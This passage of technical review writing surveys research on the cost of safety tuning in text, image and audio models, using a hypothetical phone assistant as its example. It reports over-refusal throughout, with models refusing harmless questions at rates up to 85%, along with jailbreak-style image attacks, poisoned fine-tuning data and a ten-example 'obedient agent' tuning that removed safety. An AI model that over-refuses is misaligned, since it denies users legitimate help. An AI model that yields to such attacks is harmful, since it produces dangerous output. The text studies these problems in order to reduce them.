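They also tried a method that pushes the model's internal states on harmful inputs toward a random vector, instead of using refusals as training targets. Ordinary training on harmless examples protects everything else. The model then refused only 7.56% of the questions beginning with "Share", but it lost 1.3 to 1.8 points on three of the four image tests, slightly more than with refusal training. Because the model refused much less, some of this small loss may come from interference.

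The wording of the safe responses also matters. As the last section described, Ding and colleagues found far more over-refusal when the safe responses began with "I'm sorry". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings, even those without an explicit refusal, can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues. So removing the apology may not be enough to prevent over-refusal if every safe response still starts the same way.

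### Right answers in the wrong form

*SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of forgetting in image models. In "superficial forgetting", the model answers in the wrong format, such as a word where the test expects an option's letter. In "essential forgetting", the format is right but the content is wrong.

LLaVA-1.5 was trained on eight image tasks in sequence, beginning with ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. After all eight tasks, the fully finetuned model scored 2.95% on ScienceQA. When the training was repeated with 20% of each task's examples converted into other answer styles, such as yes/no questions and short explanations, the model scored 74.50%.

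Training the model on several formats cut the average loss across all eight tasks from 30.4 points to 15.4, removing about half of the apparent forgetting. The researchers suggest that varied formats may also have slightly reduced the real loss of knowledge, which would mean that format doesn't explain all of the improvement. The experiment used ordinary tasks, not safety tuning, but safety data also tend to have a narrow style.

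A model can also score below chance by applying a habit to the wrong question. In *Fine-Tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen vision model to name the object in a picture by choosing from four options. They then asked other questions about similar pictures, such as where an animal lives, and made the object's name one of the wrong options. The model answered 42.05% of these questions correctly before training and 5.55% after, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

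The trained model scored 42.95% when the object's name was not among the options. It had kept much of the relevant knowledge, but it tended to choose the object's name regardless of the question. The prompt told it to reply with a single letter, so the scorer could easily read its answers.

Safety training may also teach reasoning models to reason too briefly. In the DirectRefusal dataset, every chain of thought is one short sentence. A model trained on it may also think too briefly about maths problems and get them wrong, which would look like lost ability. A simple first check would be to compare the length of its reasoning on maths problems before and after tuning.

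### What happened on MME?

When Lee and colleagues tuned their vision model on VLGuard, its MME score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%, while its MMBench and SEED-Bench scores fell by only a few points. Guessing would score about 50% on MME, so lost visual ability can't explain most of the drop. A general loss of vision should also have lowered the other two scores more, since those tests have four options per question.

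Spreading refusal could explain it if something about MME questions, possibly their wording, triggers refusals. MME questions ask for a yes or a no, so they rarely begin with "what", the word that opens most of VLGuard's harmless questions. The tuned model may have been trained on too few answers to questions phrased any other way. This is a guess based on word counts by Chen, Yao and colleagues, who didn't test MME.

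A change in answer format could explain the low score equally well. Lee and colleagues extracted an answer from each response and counted it only if it exactly matched the correct one. If the model had started to reply in full sentences, the scoring program might have missed a "yes" in one of them but still found the option letters on the other tests. The ScienceQA result of 2.95% shows that a change of style can produce a score this low.

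The published scores don't show which of these happened, but reading a hundred of the responses probably would. Another test is to count whichever of "yes" and "no" has the higher probability as the model's answer, which removes both refusals and formatting problems. A score near 61% would mean the model had kept its ability, while a score near 50% would mean it was guessing. Until someone checks, the 22-point fall in Lee and colleagues' average is poor evidence that safety tuning made the model worse at interpreting images.

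### Why unfamiliar wording may do more damage

Safety data usually come from another model or from human writers, so their wording differs from what the model being tuned would write. Supervised training raises the probability of every word in the example (strictly, every token, which is a word or part of one). The push on a word's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so a word with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1 and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. With unfamiliar text, many of the large pushes change the model's style, which is unrelated to safety. These pushes make the total change d larger and more likely to conflict with other abilities.

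In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety data does less harm to a model's other abilities when it resembles the model's own outputs. The refusals they trained on, which included reasoning, came from SafeChain, which other researchers had built from the outputs of a DeepSeek-R1 model. A related DeepSeek model lost much less accuracy from this training than two unrelated models did. But the DeepSeek model also became only slightly safer, so it may have learned less from the data.

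*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, by Xie, Huang and colleagues, tests the idea more directly. Before training, the target model rewrites the reasoning and answer of each safety example in its own words. A filter replaces a rewrite with the original text if it exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task instead of doing it. Training then uses the same settings as before.

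They applied this to s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the reasoning model that Huang and colleagues tested. Before safety tuning, it averaged 57.8% on four tests of reasoning and knowledge and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests. The table gives both figures after tuning on each of three datasets.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, rewritten |
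|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the data recovered most of the lost accuracy for DirectRefusal, more than half for R1-ACT and about a fifth for STAR-1, with little or no loss of safety. All three models still scored at least 9 points below their starting accuracy. On the 32-billion-parameter version, training with DirectRefusal lowered average accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original wording and to 60.1% with the rewritten data. (The improvements of 30.2% and 21.2% in the last section are in percentage points.)

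When Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In a second experiment, they kept the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from zero to 100%, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include a run on 600 original examples, but accuracy for that run was 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second. The changes in accuracy within each experiment are much larger than this gap, but the individual numbers may not be very precise.

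One study attributes the damage to distribution shift, the distance between the model's outputs before and after tuning. The evidence is less direct than it looks, because the study measured this distance on the model's answers to maths problems. If a model starts to refuse those problems or answer them in one line, its outputs will be less similar to the old ones and also less accurate. The distance and the loss of accuracy would then be correlated, whatever the cause.

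Their observations suggest that this happened. They found that the tuned models often responded to harmless questions that look dangerous by repeating stock phrases from the safety data, such as "I should not answer this question", and they attribute the low word overlap in the maths comparison to this repetition. If they are right, some of the lost maths points were refusals. Rewriting also replaces DirectRefusal's single fixed thought with varied reasoning, so it may help by keeping refusals from spreading and reasoning from getting shorter, as well as by reducing interference. The practical advice to rewrite safety data in the model's own words holds up either way.

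### Hidden or erased?

Even when a model makes a real attempt and gets the answer wrong, it may still have the knowledge but no longer apply it to the task. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*.

Researchers trained a model on facts about 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about those people. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. During these steps, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions, as in the two-weight example.

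To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model for one pass on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this after the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% when they did it at the end. The retraining data didn't contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept them all along.

Safety can come back in the same way. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, and its rate of safe responses fell from 100% to zero. Training on ten refusals raised the rate to about 99%. The phone company has the opposite problem, but this result shows that we may learn little from a score of zero about what a model has kept.

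*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way that new training can hide old facts. Questions of the same kind produce partly similar internal states. If the answers in the new training data are also concentrated in one part of the vocabulary, each update pushes all of these states in the same direction, including those for old facts. The old facts stay distinct from one another, but this common shift tilts the output toward the new answers. Smaller changes, specific to each fact, build up more slowly and cause the lasting damage. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the outputs of a small transformer, the sudden collapse in its recall of old facts disappeared and only a slow decline remained.

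They also trained OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, then recovered as the same training continued. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered by itself. The researchers think this is because the type of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts but somewhat reduced recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

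Refusal training looks like an extreme version of this, because thousands of different requests lead to nearly the same opening words. If the mechanism carries over, safety tuning may hide many abilities without erasing them. More of the same training probably wouldn't bring them back, since it rewards a shared shift toward refusal. Removing the strongest direction might also remove the refusals. This is a conjecture, because Palit and colleagues studied facts in one pretrained model, not refusals.

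A fall in a benchmark score, even the 31 points that s1.1-32B lost after training on direct refusals, therefore doesn't prove that an ability is gone. The phone company could run a recovery test by retraining a copy of the assistant on a few hundred recorded questions about some topics and then testing it on others. It should give the same retraining to a version that never learned the job, to see how much the retraining teaches by itself. If the assistant improves far more than that version, it had kept the ability. If it doesn't, the ability may be gone, or the company may have used too few examples or the wrong ones.

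## What changes when data are scarce?

The recovery test described above needs several hundred recorded questions, but the phone company may have deleted its callers' recordings for privacy reasons. It probably also has few recordings of harmful requests, because callers rarely make them. These two shortages cause different problems.

With few safety examples, the company has to repeat each one many times. The model may then overfit, memorizing those examples without learning what makes a request harmful. It can also learn a shortcut. If the company synthesizes its harmful recordings and takes its harmless ones from real calls, a model could fit the training data perfectly by refusing every synthetic voice. Correct labels don't prevent such mistakes, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing remedies explain little about why models trained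 on correct labels still refuse harmless requests.

If the company has little of the original task data, it can't mix enough into safety training to preserve the assistant's original skill, and it may not notice damage. If the assistant answers 90% of questions correctly and the company has 100 left for testing, chance alone can move the score by about 6 points either way, so the company could easily miss a real loss of 4 points. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 2 points. Small tests can also miss over-refusal. An assistant that refuses none of 60 harmless test requests could still refuse about 5% of such requests in general.

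Yang, Chun and colleagues point out that before AOR-Bench, researchers measured over-refusal in audio models with text tests converted to speech. Such tests can't detect refusals caused by a caller's tone or background noise.

### Safety tuning with 1,400 synthetic recordings

For *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) had no safety dataset made for audio models, so they converted written questions from BeaverTails to speech with synthetic American voices. BeaverTails is a text dataset covering 14 categories of harm. They then tuned three generations of Qwen audio models, freezing the audio encoder and using a LoRA adapter to change the language model. Each run made ten passes through 1,400 recordings and took about 35 minutes on two processors.

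They compared four supervised recipes:

- **Full answers.** The model learns complete safe answers to a random mix of harmful and harmless questions.
- **First word, random questions.** The model learns only how to begin. For 700 harmful questions the target is "I", as in "I'm sorry". For 700 unrelated harmless questions it is the word the original model would have used.
- **First word, paired questions.** The targets are the same, but each harmless question is a harmful one with one to three words changed. "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" becomes a question about befriending cats.
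- **Interrupted answers.** The model sees up to ten tokens of a harmful answer and learns to break off and refuse. It learns full answers to the paired harmless questions.

Each cell below gives the attack success rate for spoken questions with a written instruction, followed by the over-refusal rate. Both are percentages.

| | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 56.65 / 1.14 | 28.11 / 1.31 | 10.00 / 1.66 |
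| Full answers | 24.86 / 0.40 | 19.66 / 0.74 | 34.00 / 0.29 |
| First word, random questions | 2.11 / 18.06 | 1.94 / 16.63 | 0.80 / 8.00 |
| First word, paired questions | 7.60 / 7.83 | 2.63 / 10.11 | 2.23 / 6.17 |
| Interrupted answers | 0.34 / 85.49 | 2.51 / 16.69 | 1.94 / 34.23 |

Interrupted answers cut Qwen-Audio's attack success rate from 56.65% to 0.34%, the lowest in the table, but raised its over-refusal rate from 1.14% to 85.49%. The same recordings and recipe gave Qwen2-Audio an over-refusal rate of 16.69%, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation. Qwen-Audio had the weakest safety training of the three models, and its internal states for harmful and harmless questions were mixed together. It may have learned to break off nearly every answer because it couldn't yet distinguish the two kinds of question.

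Training on full answers made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, raising its attack success rate from 10% to 34%. Over-refusal fell in all three models. Perhaps many of the safe answers in the data weren't refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to answer.

Paired questions led to less over-refusal than random ones in every model, with the largest difference in Qwen-Audio (7.83% against 18.06%). But they also led to less safety. Qwen-Audio's attack success rate was 7.60% with paired questions and 2.11% with random ones. Xue and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they matched harmless examples to harmful ones in a text model. For a company with a fixed number of recordings, pairing is still an easy way to reduce over-refusal, because a language model can write the harmless versions.

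None of these runs varied the number of recordings, so they can't show how much a larger set would have helped. Zong and colleagues did vary it for an image model, from 100 to 2,000 safety examples, always with 5,000 ordinary ones. A small number was enough to improve safety against plain harmful requests, and adding more mainly helped against prompts that demanded a compliant opening. In another run, none of the 500 safety examples were about privacy, yet the model refused all the privacy-related images in the test. A small safety set may therefore not need to cover every kind of harm.

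### Moving internal states

Yang and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't train on words at all. Just before a model writes its first word, its last layer produces a list of numbers, v. The output layer multiplies these by fixed weights, w, to give each possible word a score. The score for "I" is

L = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₚvₚ

where p is the length of the list. The method changes v so that this score rises for harmful questions and falls for harmless ones.

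1. Run the original model on each harmful recording, with a written instruction to refuse, and save v. Run it on the paired harmless recording without that instruction. Average the 700 differences to get a vector Δ.
2. Keep the entries of Δ that raise the score for "I" the most and set the others to zero. Call the result s.
3. Set a fixed target for each recording. For a harmful one, this is the original model's v plus s. For a harmless one, it is v minus s.
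4. Train the adapter to bring the model's v close to these targets. Add a penalty equal to the sum of the squared changes to the weights.

Suppose v has three entries, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and Δ = (0.3, 0.4, 0.2). The entries of Δ change the score by 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1. If the method keeps the two that raise it, s = (0.3, 0, 0.2). The targets raise the score for "I" by 0.7 on harmful recordings and lower it by 0.7 on harmless ones.

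Yang and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it needs no written answers, although someone still has to label the recordings as harmful or harmless. Keeping more entries makes the model safer but increases over-refusal. With 12.5% kept, Qwen-Audio had an attack success rate of 21.14% and an over-refusal rate of 1.37%. With 51%, the rates were 7.54% and 2.51%. Yang and colleagues seem to have chosen the share for each model using these same test results, which would make the final figures slightly too favorable. When data are scarce, there is often no spare set for making this choice.

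In the next table, each cell gives the over-refusal rate in percent, followed by a score for speech chat from 0 to 10.

| | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 1.14 / 6.03 | 1.31 / 6.86 | 1.66 / 5.59 |
| First word, paired questions | 7.83 / 5.56 | 10.11 / 6.83 | 6.17 / 5.24 |
| Moved states, with weight penalty | 2.51 / 5.43 | 2.06 / 6.83 | 2.17 / 5.53 |
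| Moved states, no weight penalty | 4.46 / 4.66 | 9.14 / 6.76 | 2.91 / 5.51 |

Moving internal states raised over-refusal by 0.88 points on average, far less than any of the supervised recipes that made all three models safer. Afterward, the attack success rate on spoken questions was between 2% and 8%.

The weight penalty prevented more than half of Qwen-Audio's loss in speech chat. The score fell from 6.03 to 5.43 with the penalty and to 4.66 without it, while the attack success rate differed by less than a percentage point. In Qwen2-Audio, the penalty hardly affected speech chat, but over-refusal was 2.06% with it and 9.14% without it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the penalty made little difference to either measure.

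Yang and colleagues attribute the drop without the penalty to catastrophic forgetting. Refusals probably explain little of the drop, since Qwen-Audio refused less than 5% of harmless questions. However, the answers could have changed in form as well as content. Even with the penalty, Qwen-Audio scored slightly lower on speech chat than after first-word training.

All the training speech was synthetic, and each recording came with a written instruction. Real callers have varied accents and send no written instruction, so the phone company would need to run its own tests.

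### Can text take the place of speech or images?

Written safety data are much easier to find than safety data with images. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) argued in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that written data are enough for models that accept images, because the language model processes every kind of input before answering. They used unlearning, which in this case meant training the model to make harmful answers less likely. The training also made refusals more likely and kept the model's word probabilities on harmless text close to the original's. Training on text alone cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 75.69% to 7.52% on one set of image attacks and from 37.5% to 1.79% on another.

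Zong and colleagues found almost no transfer from text to images in the same model. They finetuned it on a text-only safety dataset together with 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data. Text-only attacks stopped working, but FigStep's pictures of harmful text still succeeded 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% before.

*VLSBench* (2024) partly explains this. In many image safety tests, the written question already reveals the harm, so the model can refuse without understanding the picture. Text-only training works well on such tests. Training with images is better when only the picture reveals the harm, as when someone shows a picture of a bomb and asks how to make the object.

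This doesn't account for all of Zong and colleagues' results. One of their tests pairs harmless images with openly harmful written requests, and text-only tuning lowered the attack success rate on this test only from 87.46% to 85.13%. The 5,000 ordinary examples may be responsible. If nearly all the image questions in training get an answer, the model could learn to refuse written requests but answer anything that comes with a picture. Chakraborty and colleagues used no images in their text-only training, so it could not have taught their model this pattern. If this guess is right, ordinary examples can protect abilities but also prevent refusals from carrying over to requests with images.

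Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, repeated text-only unlearning on three image models. The attack success rate on FigStep fell below 5% in all three, but the researchers recovered up to 58–69% of the suppressed behavior by showing harmful requests in a wider range of visual styles. After this training, they tested ability only on written questions, so they would not have noticed if a model had started refusing most harmless pictures of text.

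After training on image data in a separate experiment, IDEFICS fell from 24% to 12% on ordinary image questions, while the other two models held steady. IDEFICS scored 31.7% when training was limited to the 30% of its adapter parts that most affected how safety carried over to text. These parts were chosen using about 50 examples of written requests, which were not used for training. Even a very small set of examples in the input type missing from the training data can therefore help decide which parts of a model to change.

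An intervention learned from text can also be too strong for other inputs. *SGM* (2025) compares two adjustments to the neurons of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one computed from text and one from image–text pairs. Both gave the same rate of harmful output, but the text version produced answers shorter than 50 tokens for 161 of 313 test prompts, compared with 3 for the image–text version. This suggests the text version often ended answers too early.

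Training on speech and training on its transcript can even have opposite effects on safety. When Roh and colleagues finetuned Audio Flamingo 3 on harmless questions, its attack success rate fell from 7.69% to 2.12% with transcripts but rose to 20.19% with recordings of the same questions. In Qwen2.5-Omni, text usually did more damage than audio. They attribute the difference to how closely each model's speech input matches its text input. They studied task training that erodes safety, so the result doesn't directly predict how text-only safety tuning would affect the phone assistant.

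### Making the missing input inside the model

*SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts with written safety data and makes synthetic embeddings to replace the missing images, videos or recordings. An embedding here is the set of vectors that an encoder produces from its input. A synthetic embedding doesn't need to correspond to anything a person could see or hear, as long as the model responds as if it contained the intended content.

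For an audio model, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini finds the harmful phrase in a written request and replaces it with "this activity" or "this product". It also turns an activity into a sentence, such as "a man is laundering money".
2. The encoder converts a silent clip into an embedding, E, as a starting point.
3. The method asks the model what is in the audio and sets the desired answer to speech that contains the harmful phrase or sentence. It also asks about the style and sets an answer such as an angry female speaker, which adds variety.
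4. Gradient descent changes E to make both answers more probable. All the model's weights stay frozen.
5. The finished embedding joins the reworded request and a safe response to make one training example. During safety tuning, E takes the place of the encoder's output.

If x₁ and x₂ are the two questions and y₁ and y₂ the desired answers, step 4 minimizes

−½ [log P(y₁ | x₁, E) + log P(y₂ | x₂, E)]

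This works like ordinary training, except that the input is changed to suit the model. Making one audio embedding takes about 12 seconds on a single graphics card. When Lu and colleagues asked about the content in different words, the audio model still gave the intended answer 97% of the time, compared with 70% for the video model.

The comparison of SEA with text-only training used the same 3,000 requests for both, a third of them harmless. Attack success rates are averages over four kinds of test.

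| | Before | Text only, supervised | SEA, supervised | Text only, DPO | SEA, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, images (%) | 41.70 | 13.33 | 1.93 | 24.87 | 9.95 |
| Attack success, video (%) | 52.71 | 8.65 | 0.34 | 8.28 | 3.56 |
| Attack success, audio (%) | 20.18 | 11.93 | 2.26 | 16.40 | 4.90 |
| MME (images) | 1486 | 1157 | 1114 | 1433 | 1463 |
| MVBench (video) | 63.62 | 61.85 | 62.25 | 62.65 | 62.95 |
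| Speech chat (audio) | 5.47 | 5.58 | 4.87 | 5.58 | 5.57 |

SEA made all three models safer than text-only training did. The starting rate for video is uncertain, because the paper also gives an average of 34.52% for the same model. The advantage is smaller for the phone company than the averages suggest, because SEA's large gains came from tests that split a request between speech and writing, which a phone caller can't do. When the whole request was spoken, Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate was 7.70% before training, 4.85% after text-only DPO and 4.61% after DPO with SEA. Supervised training with SEA lowered it further, to 2.24%.

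That safer version scored 0.60 points lower than the original on speech chat, and it also scored lower on sound and music. Yang and colleagues criticize SEA for harming speech chat, but their criticism applies only to the supervised version, since the DPO version scored 5.57. DPO's reference copy may have helped. DPO also used a tenth of the supervised learning rate, so lighter training could be the reason.

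Lu and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, which is an important gap because two thirds of the training requests were harmful. The supervised image model's score fell by a quarter on MME, the yes-or-no test on which the score of Lee and colleagues' model collapsed. Refusals spreading to harmless questions or a change in answer format could have contributed to the drop.

### When the original task data are missing

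A company that finetunes someone else's model may not have the data that model was trained on. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) had this problem with two of their image models. They added 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data to every safety training run, even though these two models were trained on different data.

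With VLGuard as the safety data, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about images, rose from 55.10% to 56.36%. The two models whose training data were unavailable lost accuracy: LLaVA-NeXT fell from 64.98% to 53.15% and Yi-VL from 66.20% to 59.32%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the mismatched data caused the losses, but the models also differ in other ways, and Yi-VL improved on science questions after the same training.

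The main experiment used no harmful requests. It used 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, with the answers replaced by refusals, and the 5,000 ordinary examples. LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.2% on FigStep and from 96.37% to 5.60% on another image test.

Refusals made up 29% of the training examples. A model that couldn't recognize harm should have refused roughly that share of all requests, but the finetuned model refused most harmful requests and few ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that it could still recognize harm but had learned from its image training to answer every question about a picture. If the same is true of audio models, the phone company may need fewer harmful recordings than it expects.

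The experiment also shows how easily a loss can go unnoticed. Accuracy on VizWiz and the science questions changed by less than a point, and over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 8.0% to 9.6%. But on MMInstruct, a different set of ordinary image instructions, the share of requests the model answered fell from 100% to 88.4%, and for the 13-billion-parameter version it fell to 85.9%. Many of the medical questions had asked for an image description, and the models had apparently learned to refuse such requests. If the phone company attached refusals to its recorded factual questions, it could likewise teach the assistant to refuse questions it is meant to answer.

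Substitute data can help with over-refusal. When Zong and colleagues replaced the 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples with 5,000 text-only instructions from Alpaca, the over-refusal rate was 18.9%, compared with 19.2% for the LLaVA examples. The average score on image questions was 61.5, compared with 61.4 for the original model. A model can also generate its own replacement examples, as the next section explains, and some forms of gradient projection need only a small reference set.

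### Are fewer, chosen examples safer?

Companies have enough written preference data to choose which to use. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a chosen 5% of the data does less damage than training on the full set. They trained two models with DPO on 42,537 pairs of responses from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences.

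General ability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, science questions, coding and maths. Preference accuracy is the share of new response pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. All figures are changes in points. Selective DPO is an earlier method that chooses examples only by how well they teach preferences.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, general ability | Llama-3.1-8B, preference accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, general ability | Qwen2.5-7B, preference accuracy |
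|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −5.42 | +8.67 | −1.49 | +8.06 |
| Random 5% | −1.08 | +7.00 | −0.70 | +3.46 |
| 5% chosen by Selective DPO | −5.41 | +10.53 | −3.42 | +8.91 |
| 5% chosen by Kim and colleagues | −0.93 | +10.82 | −0.13 | +8.37 |

The method gives each pair a risk score with three parts. The first is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that the original model gives the two responses. If the model already strongly favors the preferred response, the pair teaches it little, and if it strongly favors the rejected one, training has to change the weights a lot. The second is the difference in length, which matters because DPO adds up log-probabilities over whole responses, so a large difference can outweigh the quality of the responses. The third is how much the wording resembles data for general abilities. The method scales each part to run from 0 to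 1, adds them with an adjustable weight on the third, and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals.

To test each part, Kim and colleagues divided the data into fifths by risk and trained a separate model on each. Between the lowest and highest fifths, the loss of general ability grew from 0.08 to 3.48 points when they sorted by the difference in probability, and from 0.38 to 2.19 when they sorted by length. Similar wording predicted smaller gains in preference accuracy but not lost ability, although under their theory it should produce conflicting gradients. A company without its original task data could still use the two parts that predict lost ability, because they require only the model and the preference pairs.

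Most of the benefit to Llama's general ability came from using fewer examples. Training on a random 5% of the data reduced the loss in ability by 4.34 points, and careful selection reduced it by only another 0.15, slightly more than the 0.12 that one extra correct answer on the 164-problem coding test would add to the average. Selection made a clearer difference for Qwen, and also for Llama on the helpfulness part of the data, where the loss was 2.09 points with random pairs and 0.86 with chosen ones. Selection also improved preference accuracy much more than random sampling did.

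A small dataset can still do a lot of damage, since training Llama on the 5% of the data selected by Selective DPO reduced its general ability as much as training on the full set. The amount of training also matters. Kim and colleagues made three passes through the data in batches of 128, or about 1,000 weight updates for the full set and 50 for 5%. They didn't test 5% of the data with 1,000 updates. Yang and colleagues made ten passes through their 1,400 recordings in batches of 16, or 875 updates. A company that repeats a few recordings that often may get little of the protection that Kim and colleagues found.

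Kim and colleagues did not measure attack success or over-refusal. A model could give preferred responses a higher probability and still answer harmful requests or refuse too many harmless ones. The phone company could use their risk score to discard the riskiest written pairs, but it would still need to test attack success and over-refusal with spoken requests.

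## Does replaying earlier data prevent the loss?

Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks or behaviour into new training so that the model is less likely to forget them. It can work very well in speech recognition. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes an adapter that connects a speech encoder to a language model, which can then transcribe 28 languages. Further training on Ukrainian alone raised the word error rate on Spanish from 4.09% to 90.34%. Mixing in 1,000 recordings from each earlier language kept the Spanish error rate to 4.82%, and the model still learned Ukrainian.

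For 28 languages that comes to 28,000 recordings, far more than the phone company has. The company's new training also differs more from the old, because it teaches the assistant to refuse some questions and not others. Most experiments on replay and safety replay refusals to preserve safety while a model learns a task, rather than replaying the task while it learns safety. But they still show how the different kinds of replay behave.

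### Practising answers or matching scores

A training run with replay draws on the new examples and on a buffer, a small store of earlier ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado use this loss:

L = CE(new answers) + β · CE(replayed answers) + α · MSE(current logits, stored logits)

Cross-entropy (CE), the usual loss in supervised training, is the average of −log p over the words of the desired answer, where p is the probability the model gives each word. Logits are the scores a model gives all possible next words before converting them to probabilities. MSE is the mean squared difference between the model's logits and those of an earlier copy of the model on the same replayed example.

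With β = 1 and α = 0, this is experience replay, and the model trains on the stored answers. With β = 0 and α = 1, it is Dark Experience Replay (DER), a form of distillation in which the model is trained only to match the earlier copy's scores (logits). DER++ uses both terms. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues introduced DER in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) and stored logits from many points during training. The safety studies below compute them once, before task training begins.

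The two replay terms, distillation and experience replay's cross-entropy, can push a model in different directions. Suppose a reply can start with "Sorry", "Sure" or "The", and the earlier copy's logits for a harmful request are 2, 1 and 0, which give "Sorry" a probability of 67%. If task training has changed the logits to 1, 1 and 1, the probability has fallen to 33%, and both terms raise it. Once the logits return to 2, 1 and 0, the distillation term is zero and no longer changes the model. The cross-entropy for "Sorry" is still 0.41, so experience replay keeps raising the probability of a refusal above 67%.

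### Six ways to keep a model safe during task training

*Unforgotten Safety* compares six continual-learning methods that a company could use when finetuning models on its customers' data. The researchers first trained the base version of LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful. They then used LoRA to train the model to solve school maths problems, label film reviews as positive or negative, or write Python code. The methods that need a buffer of earlier data had 250 safety examples for maths and reviews and 500 for code, or 5% of the task data.

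- DER matches the safe model's logits on the buffer.
- Refresh Learning practises the buffer's answers. Before each update, it also takes a small, noisy step that makes the model slightly worse at the task, to reduce memorization.
- A-GEM uses the buffer only to compute a safety gradient. If a task update would raise the safety loss, A-GEM removes the part responsible.
- Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) needs no buffer during task training. It adds the penalty (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)², where wᵢ* is a weight in the safe model, Fᵢ estimates how much safety depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength.
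- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) also needs no buffer. It penalizes differences between the last hidden states of the current model and the safe model on the customer's own data.
- MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it keeps the larger of the changes found in the safety-tuned and task-trained models.

Each cell gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, followed by the task score. Both are percentages.

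| | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

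The three methods with a buffer kept the attack success rate below 2% on every task. The paper reports that DER and A-GEM reduce task performance by less than 2 points, but its figures for maths show losses of 2.8 points for DER and 2.2 for A-GEM. The maths test had 500 problems, so chance could account for much of these losses. On the 164 coding problems, DER's loss was three problems and EWC's was twenty.

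When 10% of the customer's data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers, A-GEM's attack success rate rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, while DER's stayed between 1.7% and 5.9%. A-GEM is therefore a weaker choice than it looks in this table. Mixing safety examples into the training data, a much simpler method, gave 5.8% to 7.2%, with similar task scores. DER was only a few points better than that, at least by these two measures.

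The results for LwF are harder to interpret because all three of its attack success rates are the same with clean and poisoned data, so the paper may give one set of results twice. When the share of harmful maths data increased to 20%, LwF's attack success rate rose to 55.6%, whereas DER's was 4.8% even at 30%.

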